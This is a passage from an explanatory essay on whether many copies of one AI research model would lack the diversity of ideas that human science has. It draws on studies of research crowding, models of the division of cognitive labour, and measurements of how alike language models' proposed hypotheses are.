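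A laboratory also can't let its copies chase every odd result, because most are bugs or noise. Suppose the copies read a million results, ten of which are important anomalies, and flag eight of those ten along with 1% of the ordinary results. About 10,000 flags would be false alarms, and only about one flag in 1,250 would be worth following. If each follow-up requires an expensive experiment, the laboratory can test only some of the flags, and the copies will use the same judgement to choose which ones.

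Laboratories could measure the luck of their copies much better than historians can measure Goodyear's, because they can search the agents' logs. A story about an agent that stumbled on something useful proves little without a count of the oddities that agents passed over, which the logs could provide. Laboratories could also run a harder version of Engländer and colleagues' test by planting a real, unlabeled anomaly in the data of a long research project, then counting how many copies mention it and how many change their plans because of it.

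## How varied is human science today?

Human scientists also cluster around the same ideas, and several large studies have tried to measure how much. These studies suggest that human science is less varied than the objection to copies assumes, and so would be easier for copies to match.

### Safe choices in biomedicine

In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013) examined which chemicals biomedical scientists study together. They used about 6.5 million abstracts from MEDLINE, a US database of medical papers, to build a network that links any two chemicals appearing in the same paper. From 1983 to 2008, 85.8% of the links in new papers repeated known ones. Another 12.4% joined two known chemicals for the first time, and 1.8% involved a chemical new to the network.

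These shares barely changed over 25 years, although the number of untried pairs of chemicals for every known pair rose from 22 in 1983 to 188 in 2008. Most untried pairs may be worthless, but Foster and colleagues argue that scientists were neglecting many good ones.

The 85.8% is a share of links rather than papers, so it makes science look more repetitive than it is. A paper that mentions ten chemicals links 45 pairs. If 44 of those links are familiar and the other is a major discovery, the paper counts as 98% repetition. The data also leave out failed projects, and risky projects probably fail more often.

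Scientists have good reasons to choose safe projects. Papers that only repeated known links received 8.4 citations on average, compared with 11.0 for papers with a new link and 12.9 for papers with a new chemical. A scientist who wanted only citations should therefore look for a new link only if the project is at least 76% as likely to succeed as a safe one (8.4/11.0). Foster and colleagues doubt that such projects succeed that often. Prizewinners' papers introduced new chemicals more often than other scientists' papers, so some scientists may take risks in the hope of fame.

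Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015), in *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, studied how this caution affects the pace of discovery. They treated science as a series of experiments that gradually uncover a hidden network of links between molecules. They found that biomedical scientists stay close to important, well-studied molecules, which slows discovery, especially in mature fields. According to UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015), they tested thousands of other strategies on a supercomputer. The efficient strategies became riskier as a field aged, whereas real scientists took fewer risks. Publishing failed experiments also sped up discovery. These results concern how fast scientists find links between molecules, and finding them faster need not produce more cures.

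Geneticists concentrate on a small share of human genes. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (2018) reports that 5% of human protein-coding genes account for half of the publications, so a gene in that group gets, on average, 19 times as many papers as a gene outside it. At the current pace, scientists would need at least five more decades to study every gene sufficiently. Lack of imagination is part of the reason, but laboratories also often lack the materials they need to study an obscure gene, and copies of an AI researcher would have the same problem.

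Scientists also tend to combine ideas that are close together. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* found that they connect only a small percentage of the known facts about compounds, genes and diseases, and are more likely to connect facts when the papers reporting them are close together in the citation network.

### What happens when a field grows

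Large scientific fields may not explore much more ground than small ones. Evans argues in *A crowded frontier* that news of each advance now travels so quickly that scientists gather at the same frontier and imagine the same combinations of ideas.

In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) studied 90 million papers from 241 subjects. In a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year, the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers has a correlation of only 0.25 with the next year's ranking, compared with 0.74 in a field that publishes 100,000. When electrical engineers published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of the field's citations. At 100,000 papers a year, that share was 16.7%.

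Chu and Evans suggest that readers who face too many papers turn to the famous ones, and that authors then relate their own work to those papers so that others will understand it. New ideas also arrive so quickly that few have time to gain a following. In a field with 1,000 papers a year, a paper that eventually joins the 0.1% most cited typically takes nine years to do so. In a field with 100,000, it takes less than a year, so a paper that doesn't become famous at once rarely does later.

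Copies could make this worse by producing many more papers. They could read all of them, but if they share one idea of what looks promising, they may still neglect the same ones.

The study can't rule out other explanations, although field size mattered even after Chu and Evans accounted for the passage of time. Scientists can also cite the same paper without having the same ideas. The same paper has been the most cited in molecular biology every year since 1982, and it describes a way to measure how much protein a sample contains. Biologists with very different ideas can use that method, and Chu and Evans accept that molecular biology has continued to develop.

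### Has AI research narrowed?

AI companies recruit from computer science, so crowding there matters more for forecasts of AI progress than crowding in biomedicine. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, analysed 7.2 million computer-science papers published from 1990 to 2025. For each abstract, they picked out the ten most distinctive keywords, meaning words that are prominent in that abstract but uncommon in others. They then measured how unevenly each year's papers were spread over the keywords, using the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality:

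*G* = 2 Σ *i* *x*ᵢ / (*n* Σ *x*ᵢ) − (*n* + 1)/*n*

Here *n* is the number of keywords, and *x*ᵢ is the number of papers that feature the *i*th rarest keyword. *G* is 0 if every keyword is equally popular, and it approaches 1 as one keyword comes to account for nearly all keyword uses.

The coefficient stayed roughly flat until 2017, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 over eight years, a clear but not drastic change. In a field with only four keywords, for example, *G* would be 0.26 if they appeared in 10, 19, 30 and 41 papers, and 0.33 if they appeared in 7, 17, 29 and 47.

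AI's share of computer-science papers grew from 40% in 2017 to over 55% in 2025. The rise began in the year researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Lu and colleagues also recorded 918,862 cases in which an author's main subfield changed among AI, systems and theory, and 53.8% of these moves were into AI.

Lu and colleagues argue that breakthroughs use up the variety that later breakthroughs need. To test this, they treated each noun in the papers' titles and abstracts as an idea. An idea counts as established once it appears in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and as dead after three years without meeting that standard. The number of active ideas grew after AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, and again after the Transformer. Each time, it later fell below the ceiling suggested by a fitted growth curve, more steeply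 after the Transformer. There may be a similar decline after the arrival of large language models, but they say they need more years of data to be sure.

These results are weaker evidence of sameness than they appear, because the Gini coefficient measures how unevenly papers are spread across topics, not how many topics they cover. Suppose four keywords appear in 25 papers each, so *G* is 0. If researchers then publish four more papers, each with a different new keyword, the field covers twice as many topics, but *G* rises to 0.46.

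The study also covers computer science as a whole. Much of the narrowing may come from computer scientists moving into AI, which wouldn't show that AI researchers have become more alike. AI gained more new ideas and lost fewer old ones than the rest of computer science.

Nouns are also a poor measure of ideas because researchers can describe a new method in familiar words, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Study of 7.2 million papers*. Popular AI adds that the Transformer may not be the cause, since computing power, investment and commercial demand were all growing at the same time. The study also does not show that concentration will delay the next breakthrough.

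Lu and colleagues also simulated a policy used at several major AI conferences, which requires authors who submit more papers to review more. In the simulation, five of 100 scientists each submit about ten times as many papers as each of the others. The more the policy favoured these five as reviewers, the more the accepted papers clustered around their tastes. The simulation is only an illustration, with settings chosen by hand. But copies that wrote most of a field's papers and reviewed them would be an extreme case of the same problem.

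### Do AI tools make science narrower?

AI could also narrow the work of the human scientists who use it. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, using a language model trained to recognise those that used AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Yet the papers that used AI covered a 4.63% smaller range of topics, and there was 22% less interaction among the later papers that built on them.

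To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used software that turns each paper's text into a list of 768 numbers, so that papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from each field and measured the distance from each group's centre to its farthest paper. They repeated this 1,000 times and compared the medians.

The 4.63% is therefore a gap between papers that used AI and papers that didn't. It doesn't mean that natural science as a whole has narrowed by that much, which would be implausible because only 0.75% of the papers used AI. The measure depends heavily on one outlying paper in each sample. By a second measure, which considers how papers are spread across topics, AI research was also more concentrated.

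Some of the gap may come from how the papers were chosen. The AI papers all mention AI methods in their titles or abstracts, and software that compares text will probably rate any group of papers that share a method as more alike. For example, papers that use electron microscopes might cover a smaller range than papers that don't.

The 22% figure concerns citations, though people often describe it as a fall in interaction among scientists. If *n* papers cite the same earlier paper, they could cite one another at most *n*(*n* − 1)/2 times. Hao and colleagues calculated what fraction of these possible citations existed:

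engagement = 2*k* / (*n*(*n* − 1)),

where *k* is the actual number. With ten citing papers there are 45 possible citations, so nine actual ones give an engagement of 20%. A 22% reduction would bring that down to about 16%.

Hao and colleagues interpret the lower engagement as a sign of "lonely crowds", in which many scientists gather around a popular paper and unknowingly duplicate one another's work. But they also found that the papers citing an AI paper cover a slightly wider range of topics than those citing other papers, so low engagement could sometimes reflect wide usefulness instead of duplication. For example, a new image-analysis method might attract citations from cancer researchers and botanists, who have little reason to cite each other.

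Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. AI users may already have been more ambitious or better funded, although their advantage remained when the study compared scientists with similar early careers. The narrowing seems to come largely from scientists using AI most where data is plentiful. Most of the AI in the study was older machine learning, such as programs that classify images, so the study provides little evidence about AI systems that choose their own research problems.

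AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, offers a better test of cause and effect. According to NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*, hundreds of thousands of its predictions became freely available almost overnight in July 2021, so researchers can compare what scientists did before and after.

Two studies of AlphaFold's effect on protein research reached different conclusions. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, found that AlphaFold2 moved experimental work towards proteins closer to existing knowledge. Where its predictions were usable for the whole protein, scientists deposited 64% more follow-up structures of proteins they had already studied. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, looked at research that uses protein structures. They found that basic research on proteins with no known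 structure before AlphaFold rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins that had one.

The two results may be compatible, because people who determine structures and people who use them have different needs. If data attract scientists, an AI tool that supplies data about neglected subjects can broaden research.

### Could AI escape human habits?

Scientific fields can get stuck with ideas that are good enough, even when better ones exist. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (Mabrok, 2026) compares science to a walker who always takes the steepest path downhill and ends up at the bottom of the nearest valley, which may not be the deepest. Mabrok attributes this mainly to three kinds of lock-in. People find some kinds of explanation easier to think about, such as those they can picture. Their mathematical tools suit some problems better than others. Journals, funders and universities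 also reward work that fits existing theories.

An AI researcher may not face all of these constraints. A physicist who has spent years mastering one formalism has a lot to lose by switching, whereas a copy can try a rival formalism for a week and lose little. A company could also tell its copies to take more risks as a field matures, as the efficient strategies in Rzhetsky and colleagues' simulation did, and to record every failure for the others to read. There is some evidence that AI can depart from human plans, since neither AI proof of VP ≠ VNP used geometric complexity theory, the most prominent human programme.

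But AI models learn from what people have written. If most textbooks describe change with calculus, a model's training data will contain far more calculus than any alternative. Mabrok calls this the bootstrap paradox and doesn't think it is fatal, but warns that AI could amplify lock-in. AI researchers would also face incentives, even without careers and grant panels. A company decides which experiments get computing power, and it trains its models on answers that people or automatic tests reward.

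The lock-in argument is also hard to verify, because showing that science has settled on inferior theories requires comparing them with better ones that nobody has developed. Mabrok suggests that turbulence may be so hard to explain partly because physicists use the wrong mathematics, but it may be hard to explain with any mathematics.

One of Mabrok's examples is a theory that survived rejection because a separate group of researchers had different standards. In 1894, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed that the circulation of air around a wing explains its lift. Mathematical physicists at Cambridge dismissed his theory, but German researchers at Göttingen, who had a more practical tradition, developed a similar one that the British eventually accepted. If every copy of an AI researcher held the Cambridge view, there would be no separate group to develop the idea.

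### One company or the whole world

None of these studies measured how varied the ideas are inside an AI company, and companies leave much of their research unpublished. But a company's staff probably has less varied ideas than the field it hires from, so the ideas of many copies of one AI researcher could be much less varied than those of world science and still be at least as varied as those of the staff they replace.

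Extending the earlier example of 100 possible approaches shows how much the choice of standard matters. The copies still choose one of five favourites 90% of the time and spread the rest of their choices evenly over the other 95. This time, the people have the same favourites and concentrate on them to different degrees.

| 100 people | Share of choices that go to the five favourites | Approaches covered | Copies needed to match |
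|---|---|---|---|
| No crowding | 5% | 63 | about 900 |
| A crowded field | 50% | 44 | about 500 |
| One company's staff | 80% | 23 | about 200 |

The percentages are invented, and real companies may be more or less crowded. But anyone who compares copies with people who spread their choices evenly will overestimate how many copies it takes to match a real research group.

Even if a company could replace its staff with copies of one model without losing variety, the world could still lose some if every laboratory used that model, because they might all abandon the same methods.

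## Does a research community need different minds or only different assignments?

Scientists who agree about which method is best may still work on different methods if each has a reason to avoid one that many others are already using. Philosophers of science call the spread of a community's effort over rival approaches the division of cognitive labour. Several of their models have identical scientists, which makes them useful for thinking about copies of an AI researcher.

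### Two methods and one prize

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined a community of chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can work from X-ray images or build models by guesswork, and everyone agrees that using the images is more promising. If every chemist therefore uses the images, the community will fail whenever only model building would have worked.

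In one version of the model, the chance that *n* people succeed with a method is

*p* × (1 − e^(−*kn*)),

where *p* is the chance that the method would work with unlimited effort, and *k* measures how quickly it responds to extra people. To keep the algebra simple, Kitcher assumes that the two methods never both succeed. If there are *N* chemists, the best number to put on method I is

*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*.

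Suppose there are 100 chemists, *k* is 0.1, and *p* is 0.5 for method I and 0.3 for method II. The formula puts about 53 chemists on method I.

| How the chemists choose | On method I | On method II | Chance of finding the structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the more promising method | 100 | 0 | 50.0% |
| The best split for the community | 53 | 47 | 79.5% |
| Everyone tries to win a prize | 63 | 37 | 79.2% |

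In the last row, whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be that person. When all 100 chemists use method I, each has a 0.5% chance of winning. The first chemist to switch to method II would have a 2.9% chance. Others follow until switching no longer improves their chances, which happens when the chemists have divided roughly in proportion to the two methods' prospects.

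No theoretical result is more favourable to copies than this one. These chemists have the same knowledge, judgement and motives, yet 37 of them work on a method they all consider inferior, and the community does almost as well as it could.

Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, used a similar argument to explain why science gives nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. He argued that this rule spreads effort efficiently when making the same discovery again adds little. But Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, objected that the rule also discourages scientists from repeating one another's experiments, so the argument works only if published findings are reliable.

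Competition for a prize can also fail to divide the community when methods achieve very little until enough people work on them. Kitcher gives a second formula for such methods. If the prospects are the same as before, but each method needs 30 people to reach its full potential and everyone starts on method I, a chemist who leaves alone has only a 0.1% chance of winning, compared with 0.5% for staying. Chemists would improve their own chances only if at least six left together. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can take a whole group along. A company that runs copies could move 30 of them at once, which would raise the chance of success from 50% to 80%.

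Kitcher illustrated the community's problem by imagining a "philosopher-monarch" who tells every scientist what to work on. No one directs human science this way, although Viola (2015) points out in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* that institutions inside and outside science also help to divide the work. The owner of a thousand copies of one AI researcher would come much closer to having the monarch's control.

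*Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson 2015) distinguishes two meanings of "division of cognitive labour": coordination, in which people work on different projects, and cognitive diversity, in which people choose their projects in different ways. Kitcher and Strevens explain only coordination, because all the scientists in their models choose in essentially the same way.

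### Fifty copies of the best problem solver

The most famous argument for cognitive diversity comes from Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They represent a problem as a finite set *X* of possible solutions. A function *V* gives the value of each solution, and a single solution, *x*\*, has the highest value. A problem solver φ starts from any solution *x* and returns the solution φ(*x*) at which it gets stuck. Members of a group take turns, each starting where another got stuck. The theorem has four conditions:

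- A solver never makes things worse, so *V*(φ(*x*)) ≥ *V*(*x*), and running it again changes nothing, so φ(φ(*x*)) = φ(*x*).
- No solver always succeeds. For each φ, there is a starting point from which *V*(φ(*x*)) < *V*(*x*\*).
- For every solution *x* except *x*\*, at least one solver moves away from it, so φ(*x*) ≠ *x*.
- Exactly one solver has the highest average result over all starting points.

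In the theorem, solvers are drawn at random from a fixed pool, with repeats allowed and every solver having some chance of selection. With probability one, there are then numbers *N*₁ ≤ *N* for which a group of *N*₁ randomly drawn solvers does better than a group of the *N*₁ individually best solvers out of *N* drawn.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), argued that this shows very little. If the pool contains six solvers, fifty random draws will almost certainly include all six. In 10,000 draws, the best solver will come up about 1,700 times, so the "best fifty" will be fifty copies of it. The first condition implies that fifty copies get stuck wherever one does, and the third implies that the six different solvers together never get stuck. The mixed group therefore wins only because the conditions guarantee it.

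Thompson also found an error in the proof, which assumes that every move to a different solution is an improvement. Two solutions can have the same value, so one solver might move from *b* to *c* and another from *c* back to *b*, and the group would never reach *x*\*. Adding the condition that no two solutions have equal value repairs the proof.

The theorem compares a mixed group with copies of its best member, the comparison that critics of copies care about, but it assumes that extra copies add nothing. Extra copies of a language model can help because they choose partly at random, so one copy may get past a point where another is stuck.

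Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which solvers searched for the highest of 2,000 random values arranged in a ring. Each solver had three different step sizes between 1 and 20, tried them in a fixed order, and moved whenever a step led to a higher value. There are 6,840 possible solvers of this kind. Ten chosen at random worked better as a team than the ten best individual solvers.

Thompson reproduced this result but attributed it to randomness rather than diversity. When she chose groups with the highest possible score on Hong and Page's measure of diversity, they did worse than a typical random group. The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that diversity, not randomness, explains the result.

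The measure is odd because it counts the positions at which two solvers' lists differ, so it treats (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different, although both cycle through the same steps in the same order. A simpler count of the step sizes in Thompson's example supports Singer. Together, the ten best solvers use only 10 of the 20 possible step sizes, and three of them use the same three, whereas the ten random solvers use 19.

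Even so, the simulation doesn't show how often diversity beats ability in practice. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* reports a replication and concludes that the models can't give reliable evidence of when it does. According to *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?*, random groups tend to be more diverse than groups of experts if there are many possible search methods and the problem is rugged enough, with good solutions scattered among bad ones. Hong and Page's random values are an extreme case, because the neighbours of a good solution are no more likely to be good than any other solution. On smoother problems, a group of the best solvers can beat a random group. Much of AI research is presumably smoother than a list of random numbers, since a small change to a good training method often gives another fairly good one.

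### Followers, mavericks and a programming error

*Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) also compares ways of searching. It models a research topic as a map of 10,201 approaches, where height represents the importance of what an approach would reveal. Two hills rise from a flat plain. Scientists move one square at a time without seeing the whole map. "Followers" prefer neighbouring approaches that somebody has already tried, if these are better than their own. "Mavericks" prefer approaches that nobody has tried.

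In the simulation, 400 followers explored 17% of the hills, while 400 mavericks explored 90%. When ten mavericks joined the 400 followers, the whole group explored 28%. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that mavericks help followers get unstuck, and that a mixture is probably best if mavericks cost more to support.

But when Alexander and colleagues examined the code, they found that the followers were stuck because of a mistake. The program let followers return to an approach as good as their current one, when it should have required a better one. On the flat plain, where all approaches are equally worthless, most followers therefore moved back and forth between two squares forever. A coding mistake also affected a comparison group of scientists who ignored everyone else, keeping them still 98% of the time on the plain.

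Correcting the code removed the benefit of mixing. The 100 followers explored 23% of the hills by themselves and 21% when 50 mavericks joined them. The mavericks added their own discoveries but didn't help the followers make more. Mavericks also no longer outperformed scientists who ignored everyone else. Groups of 100 mavericks typically took 54 steps to find both peaks, compared with 41 for the independent scientists.

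Alexander and colleagues then tried groups in which every scientist followed the same rule: turn away from anyone who comes too close. Each scientist also had a small chance of guessing the way to the top when on a hill. A group of 100 typically found both peaks in 37 steps, faster than any of the other groups. Identical searchers can therefore do very well if they keep their distance from one another.

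They conclude only that this model fails to show the value of cognitive diversity, not that such diversity is useless. Thoma (2014), in *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited*, divides scientists into explorers, who look for new approaches, and extractors, who develop proven ones. In her model, having both kinds helps unless scientists can move only to neighbouring approaches, as in Weisberg and Muldoon's model.

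All these maps also let every scientist eventually reach every square, but there may be approaches that no copy of an AI researcher would ever try.

### Dropping a good idea too soon

Scientists can think of a good approach and then abandon it. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), the philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled scientists choosing between two methods. Each scientist uses whichever method looks better so far, judging by their own results and those of their contacts. Communities in which everyone saw everyone else's results settled on a method faster, but communities with fewer connections chose the better method more often.

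If a few unlucky results persuade everyone to abandon a method, nobody will produce the evidence that would correct the mistake. Slower communication lets some people keep using the method long enough to find out that the early results were misleading.

An example with simpler rules than Zollman's shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a new method works 60% of the time, and three laboratories each test it ten times. Each drops the method if fewer than half of the tests it knows about succeed. If the laboratories pool their 30 results, all three drop it about 10% of the time. If each looks only at its own ten results, each has a 17% chance of dropping it, but all three drop it only 0.5% of the time.

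Keeping the laboratories apart also makes a worse method more likely to stay in use. If the new method works only 40% of the time, laboratories that pool their results keep using it in 18% of cases, but when they work separately, at least one keeps using it in 75%. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* similarly argues that too little diversity makes groups settle on poor solutions, while too much can make agreement take more time and resources. The benefit of separation also shrinks when evidence is plentiful. With 100 tests per laboratory instead of ten, laboratories that pool their results would drop a new method that works 60% of the time in less than 0.1% of cases.

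Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, give the example of peptic ulcers. An influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause, and research on the bacterial hypothesis almost disappeared. A few dissenters kept pursuing it, and thirty years later Barry Marshall and Robin Warren published decisive evidence for it.

Copies that immediately see one another's results would be especially likely to make this mistake. They resemble Zollman's fully connected community, and because they have the same weights, they will tend to draw the same conclusion from the same disappointing result. Human communities usually have a few stubborn members. Kitcher mentions the geologist Alexander du Toit, who kept working on continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when calculations seemed to show that no force could move the continents.

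But a company could protect a promising idea without making any of its copies stubborn. It could divide them into groups that don't see one another's results for a month, and require each group to finish its tests before giving up. Simulations in *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* (Gomez and Lazer, 2019) suggest how to form the groups. In the long run, communities did best when people with the same knowledge worked close together, because this kept the community more varied. They also did best when people with different abilities were mixed.

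The right amount of separation depends on the problem. Alexander and colleagues modeled scientists who change one belief at a time and keep any change that improves their theory. When similar theories had similar value, sharing every improvement cut the average number of steps from about 995 to 253 in one setting. When the values of similar theories were unrelated, sharing made practically no difference to the quality of the final theories. A company can't easily tell in advance which kind of problem it has.

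### When everyone consults the same AI

In 2025, O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues simulated what happens when scientists take advice from one AI system (*Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization*). In the model, each scientist's theory and methods consist of 20 yes-or-no choices, which allows about a million combinations. The value of each choice depends on five of the others, so a change that helps one scientist can harm another. O'Brien and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each setting, each with a community of 100 scientists linked in a network.

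In each round, a scientist usually changes one choice at random and keeps the change if it helps. A quarter of the time, the scientist instead copies the best solution among their contacts if it beats their own. In some communities, the scientist may ask an AI instead of copying a contact. The standard AI picks one of the ten most successful scientists and passes on four of that person's 20 choices. A personalised AI tests all 16 combinations of the same four choices and recommends the one that best fits the scientist who asked. Scientists accept advice only if it improves their results.

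With the standard AI, the community did well at first but then settled on a poor solution. Its members' choices also became alike faster than in a community without AI, so it lost transient diversity, the temporary variety that lets a community keep several options open. When scientists used the AI for a quarter of their learning from others, the personalised version gave the best results and preserved about as much variety as having no AI. When they used it for three quarters, the community with the personalised AI also got stuck, and the best results came from giving only half the scientists access to it.

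O'Brien and colleagues then let scientists use the AI in place of their own experiments. The standard AI now always produced the worst community, and heavy use of the personalised AI was also worse than having no AI. Much of the harm arose because the AI rarely offered anything useful in later rounds, and scientists who consulted it lost the chance to explore. But frequent use of the personalised AI helped on an even more rugged problem, where each choice depended on ten others.

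The simulation is a reason to be wary of using one adviser, but it is not direct evidence that a community needs different minds. Apart from their access to AI, all 100 simulated scientists follow the same rules. They differ only in where they start, whom they know and what they happen to try, and copies of an AI researcher can differ in all these ways. The personalised AI also followed one fixed procedure, yet it preserved variety because it took account of each scientist's existing work. The simulation supports giving copies different starting points and letting them explore independently before they compare results.

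### What can a coordinator fix?

Singer and Garzino Demo argue that major breakthroughs will come from groups of different AI agents, not from one superintelligent model. They expect such groups to consider more hypotheses, pursue unpopular ones for longer, and let some members take risks while others check the evidence. They also think AI groups would avoid much of the friction that makes varied human teams hard to manage.

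Their case is weaker than it looks because they rely on Hong and Page's theorem and Weisberg and Muldoon's simulation without discussing the problems with either, and they report no experiment of their own. Parts of their case also don't require different models. They accept that instructions can make copies of one model reason in usefully different ways, for example as an economist and as a political theorist. A coordinator could also tell some copies to take risks and others to be careful.

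A coordinator who can assign work solves the problem of crowding without needing a prize, as in the earlier example of a manager who gives each of a hundred copies a different approach. The coordinator can also assign the replications that Romero's scientists avoid, though a copy that repeats another copy's experiment may repeat its mistakes.

A coordinator can often make up for bad judgement that all the copies share. Suppose that all 100 chemists in Kitcher's original example, and their coordinator, believe method II has a 1% chance of working when the true chance is 30%. Chemists who compete for the prize will never try it, because switching from method I would seem to cut their chance of winning from 0.5% to 0.1%. But a coordinator who uses Kitcher's formula will still assign about 30 people to method II, since the last 30 on method I would add almost nothing. The community then finds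 the structure 78.5% of the time, nearly as often as with correct beliefs. The coordinator would ignore method II only if method I seemed about 22,000 times more promising.

This works because there are many workers. With only ten, the same coordinator would put all ten on method I, and if method II was the one that worked, they would never find out. A company with many copies but only enough computing power for a few experiments is in much the same position.

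The coordinator also has to know that an approach exists before assigning it. In Kitcher's example, both methods fail 20% of the time even with unlimited effort. If a third method would succeed in those cases but no copy thinks of it, dividing the copies differently won't help. Asking them to criticise their own list of methods may not help much either because, as Singer and Garzino Demo point out, a model acting as its own critic still has the same gaps in its training data. A person or a different model might need to add only one method to the list, and the copies could then do the rest of the work.

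A copy also has to stick to its assignment. It may drift back to a familiar method or give up on an unfamiliar one too early, and only experiments with real agents can show whether this happens. If the coordinator is another copy, it may end the project too early for the same reason. Singer and Garzino Demo warn that a cautious manager could suppress a wild idea before anyone has developed it, and they recommend independent groups with their own goals. A company could set up such groups with copies of one model, but it would have to give each group its own computing budget and let the group continue even when the coordinator thinks it is wrong.

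## How alike are the research ideas that AI models produce?

A coordinator can assign copies only to approaches that somebody has thought of, so the diversity of the copies' research depends heavily on how varied the model's ideas are. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The 1,250 answers formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Answers were similar both within each model and across models from different companies.

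A research problem gives a model more material than a request for a metaphor does, so the model's research ideas might vary more. Several studies from 2026 test this and reach different conclusions about how narrow the ideas are, partly because they compare different things.

### Why models repeat themselves

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. This is called likelihood training because it raises the probability that the model assigns to the real text. It need not make the model repetitive. If 60% of authors facing a problem use one method and 1% use another, a perfectly trained model would use the first method in about 60% of its runs and the second in about 1%, so a thousand runs would be about as varied as a thousand authors.

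AI models learn rare patterns less reliably than common ones, and they learn only from what people wrote down. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that published papers leave out most failed experiments and abandoned ideas. A model trained on these papers therefore starts close to each field's consensus.

Preference training can narrow the range much further. Developers train the model to earn a high score *r* from software that predicts people's ratings, usually with a penalty for moving away from its original probabilities. If *p*(*y*) is the original probability of an answer *y*, and β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of this training is

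*q*(*y*) ∝ *p*(*y*) × e^(*r*(*y*)/β),

scaled so that the new probabilities *q* add up to 1. Suppose a model starts with ten equally likely research ideas, and raters score the most familiar one a single point above the other nine.

| Penalty β | Familiar idea | Each of the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 23% | 8.5% |
| 0.25 | 86% | 1.6% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 0.005% |

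A mild preference can thus become a near-certainty. This is one way that mode collapse happens, in which a model keeps returning a few likely answers when many would be acceptable. The model can still produce the other nine ideas, but an even chance of seeing a particular one now requires about 44 attempts when β is 0.25 and about 15,000 when β is 0.1, up from 7.

These numbers are invented, but Bisht and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Robert Kirk and colleagues that found preference training reduces the variety of a model's answers. Preference training may also help explain why rival companies' models resemble one another, since the companies train on overlapping text and collect ratings from people with similar tastes.

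### Ten runs of one model

To learn how alike copies of a model are, researchers have to give it the same question several times. Bisht and colleagues did this with 12 models, three each from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI. They had each model read a paper and propose one new hypothesis that went beyond it, and repeated this ten times per paper. They used 50 papers from a workshop on AI for materials science and 52 from the journal *PLOS Biology*.

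They used software to turn each hypothesis into a list of numbers, called an embedding, as Hao and colleagues did for papers, and then measured the distance between embeddings. The distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common.

| Pairs of hypotheses | Materials science | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same paper | 0.72 | 0.76 |
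| Rival companies' models, same paper | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Different papers | 0.39 | 0.30 |

For comparison, Bisht and colleagues asked the models to identify the hypothesis that a set of described experiments was testing. That question has a definite answer, and the answers from repeated runs of one model had a similarity of 0.86 to 0.88. Copies that propose new hypotheses are therefore more varied than copies that give the same answer in different words, but they are still much alike.

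Bisht and colleagues also calculated the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct items a set contains. It is

exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ),

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities, divided by the number of items. Ten identical hypotheses would score 1, and ten with nothing in common would score 10. Ten hypotheses from one model scored 2.9 in materials science and 2.6 in biology. Taking one hypothesis from each of ten models raised the scores only to 3.6 and 3.1.

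Even ten hypotheses about ten different papers scored only 6.5 in materials science, so a score of 2.9 does not mean there were three ideas. The score also adds little information beyond the average similarity. If every pair among ten hypotheses has a similarity of 0.72, the formula gives 3.1, close to the measured 2.9.

The result suggests that a company would get only a little more variety from a mixture of rival models than from copies of one model. This fits Kohli's finding that nine different models were equivalent to about two independent judges.

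Bisht and colleagues had no human comparison, so their result doesn't show that copies are less varied than people. Ten biologists who read the same paper might also propose similar hypotheses, especially since many papers end by naming the next question. The instructions also made similar hypotheses more likely by asking for a single sentence based on a gap identified in the paper.

### Ideas that start from five papers

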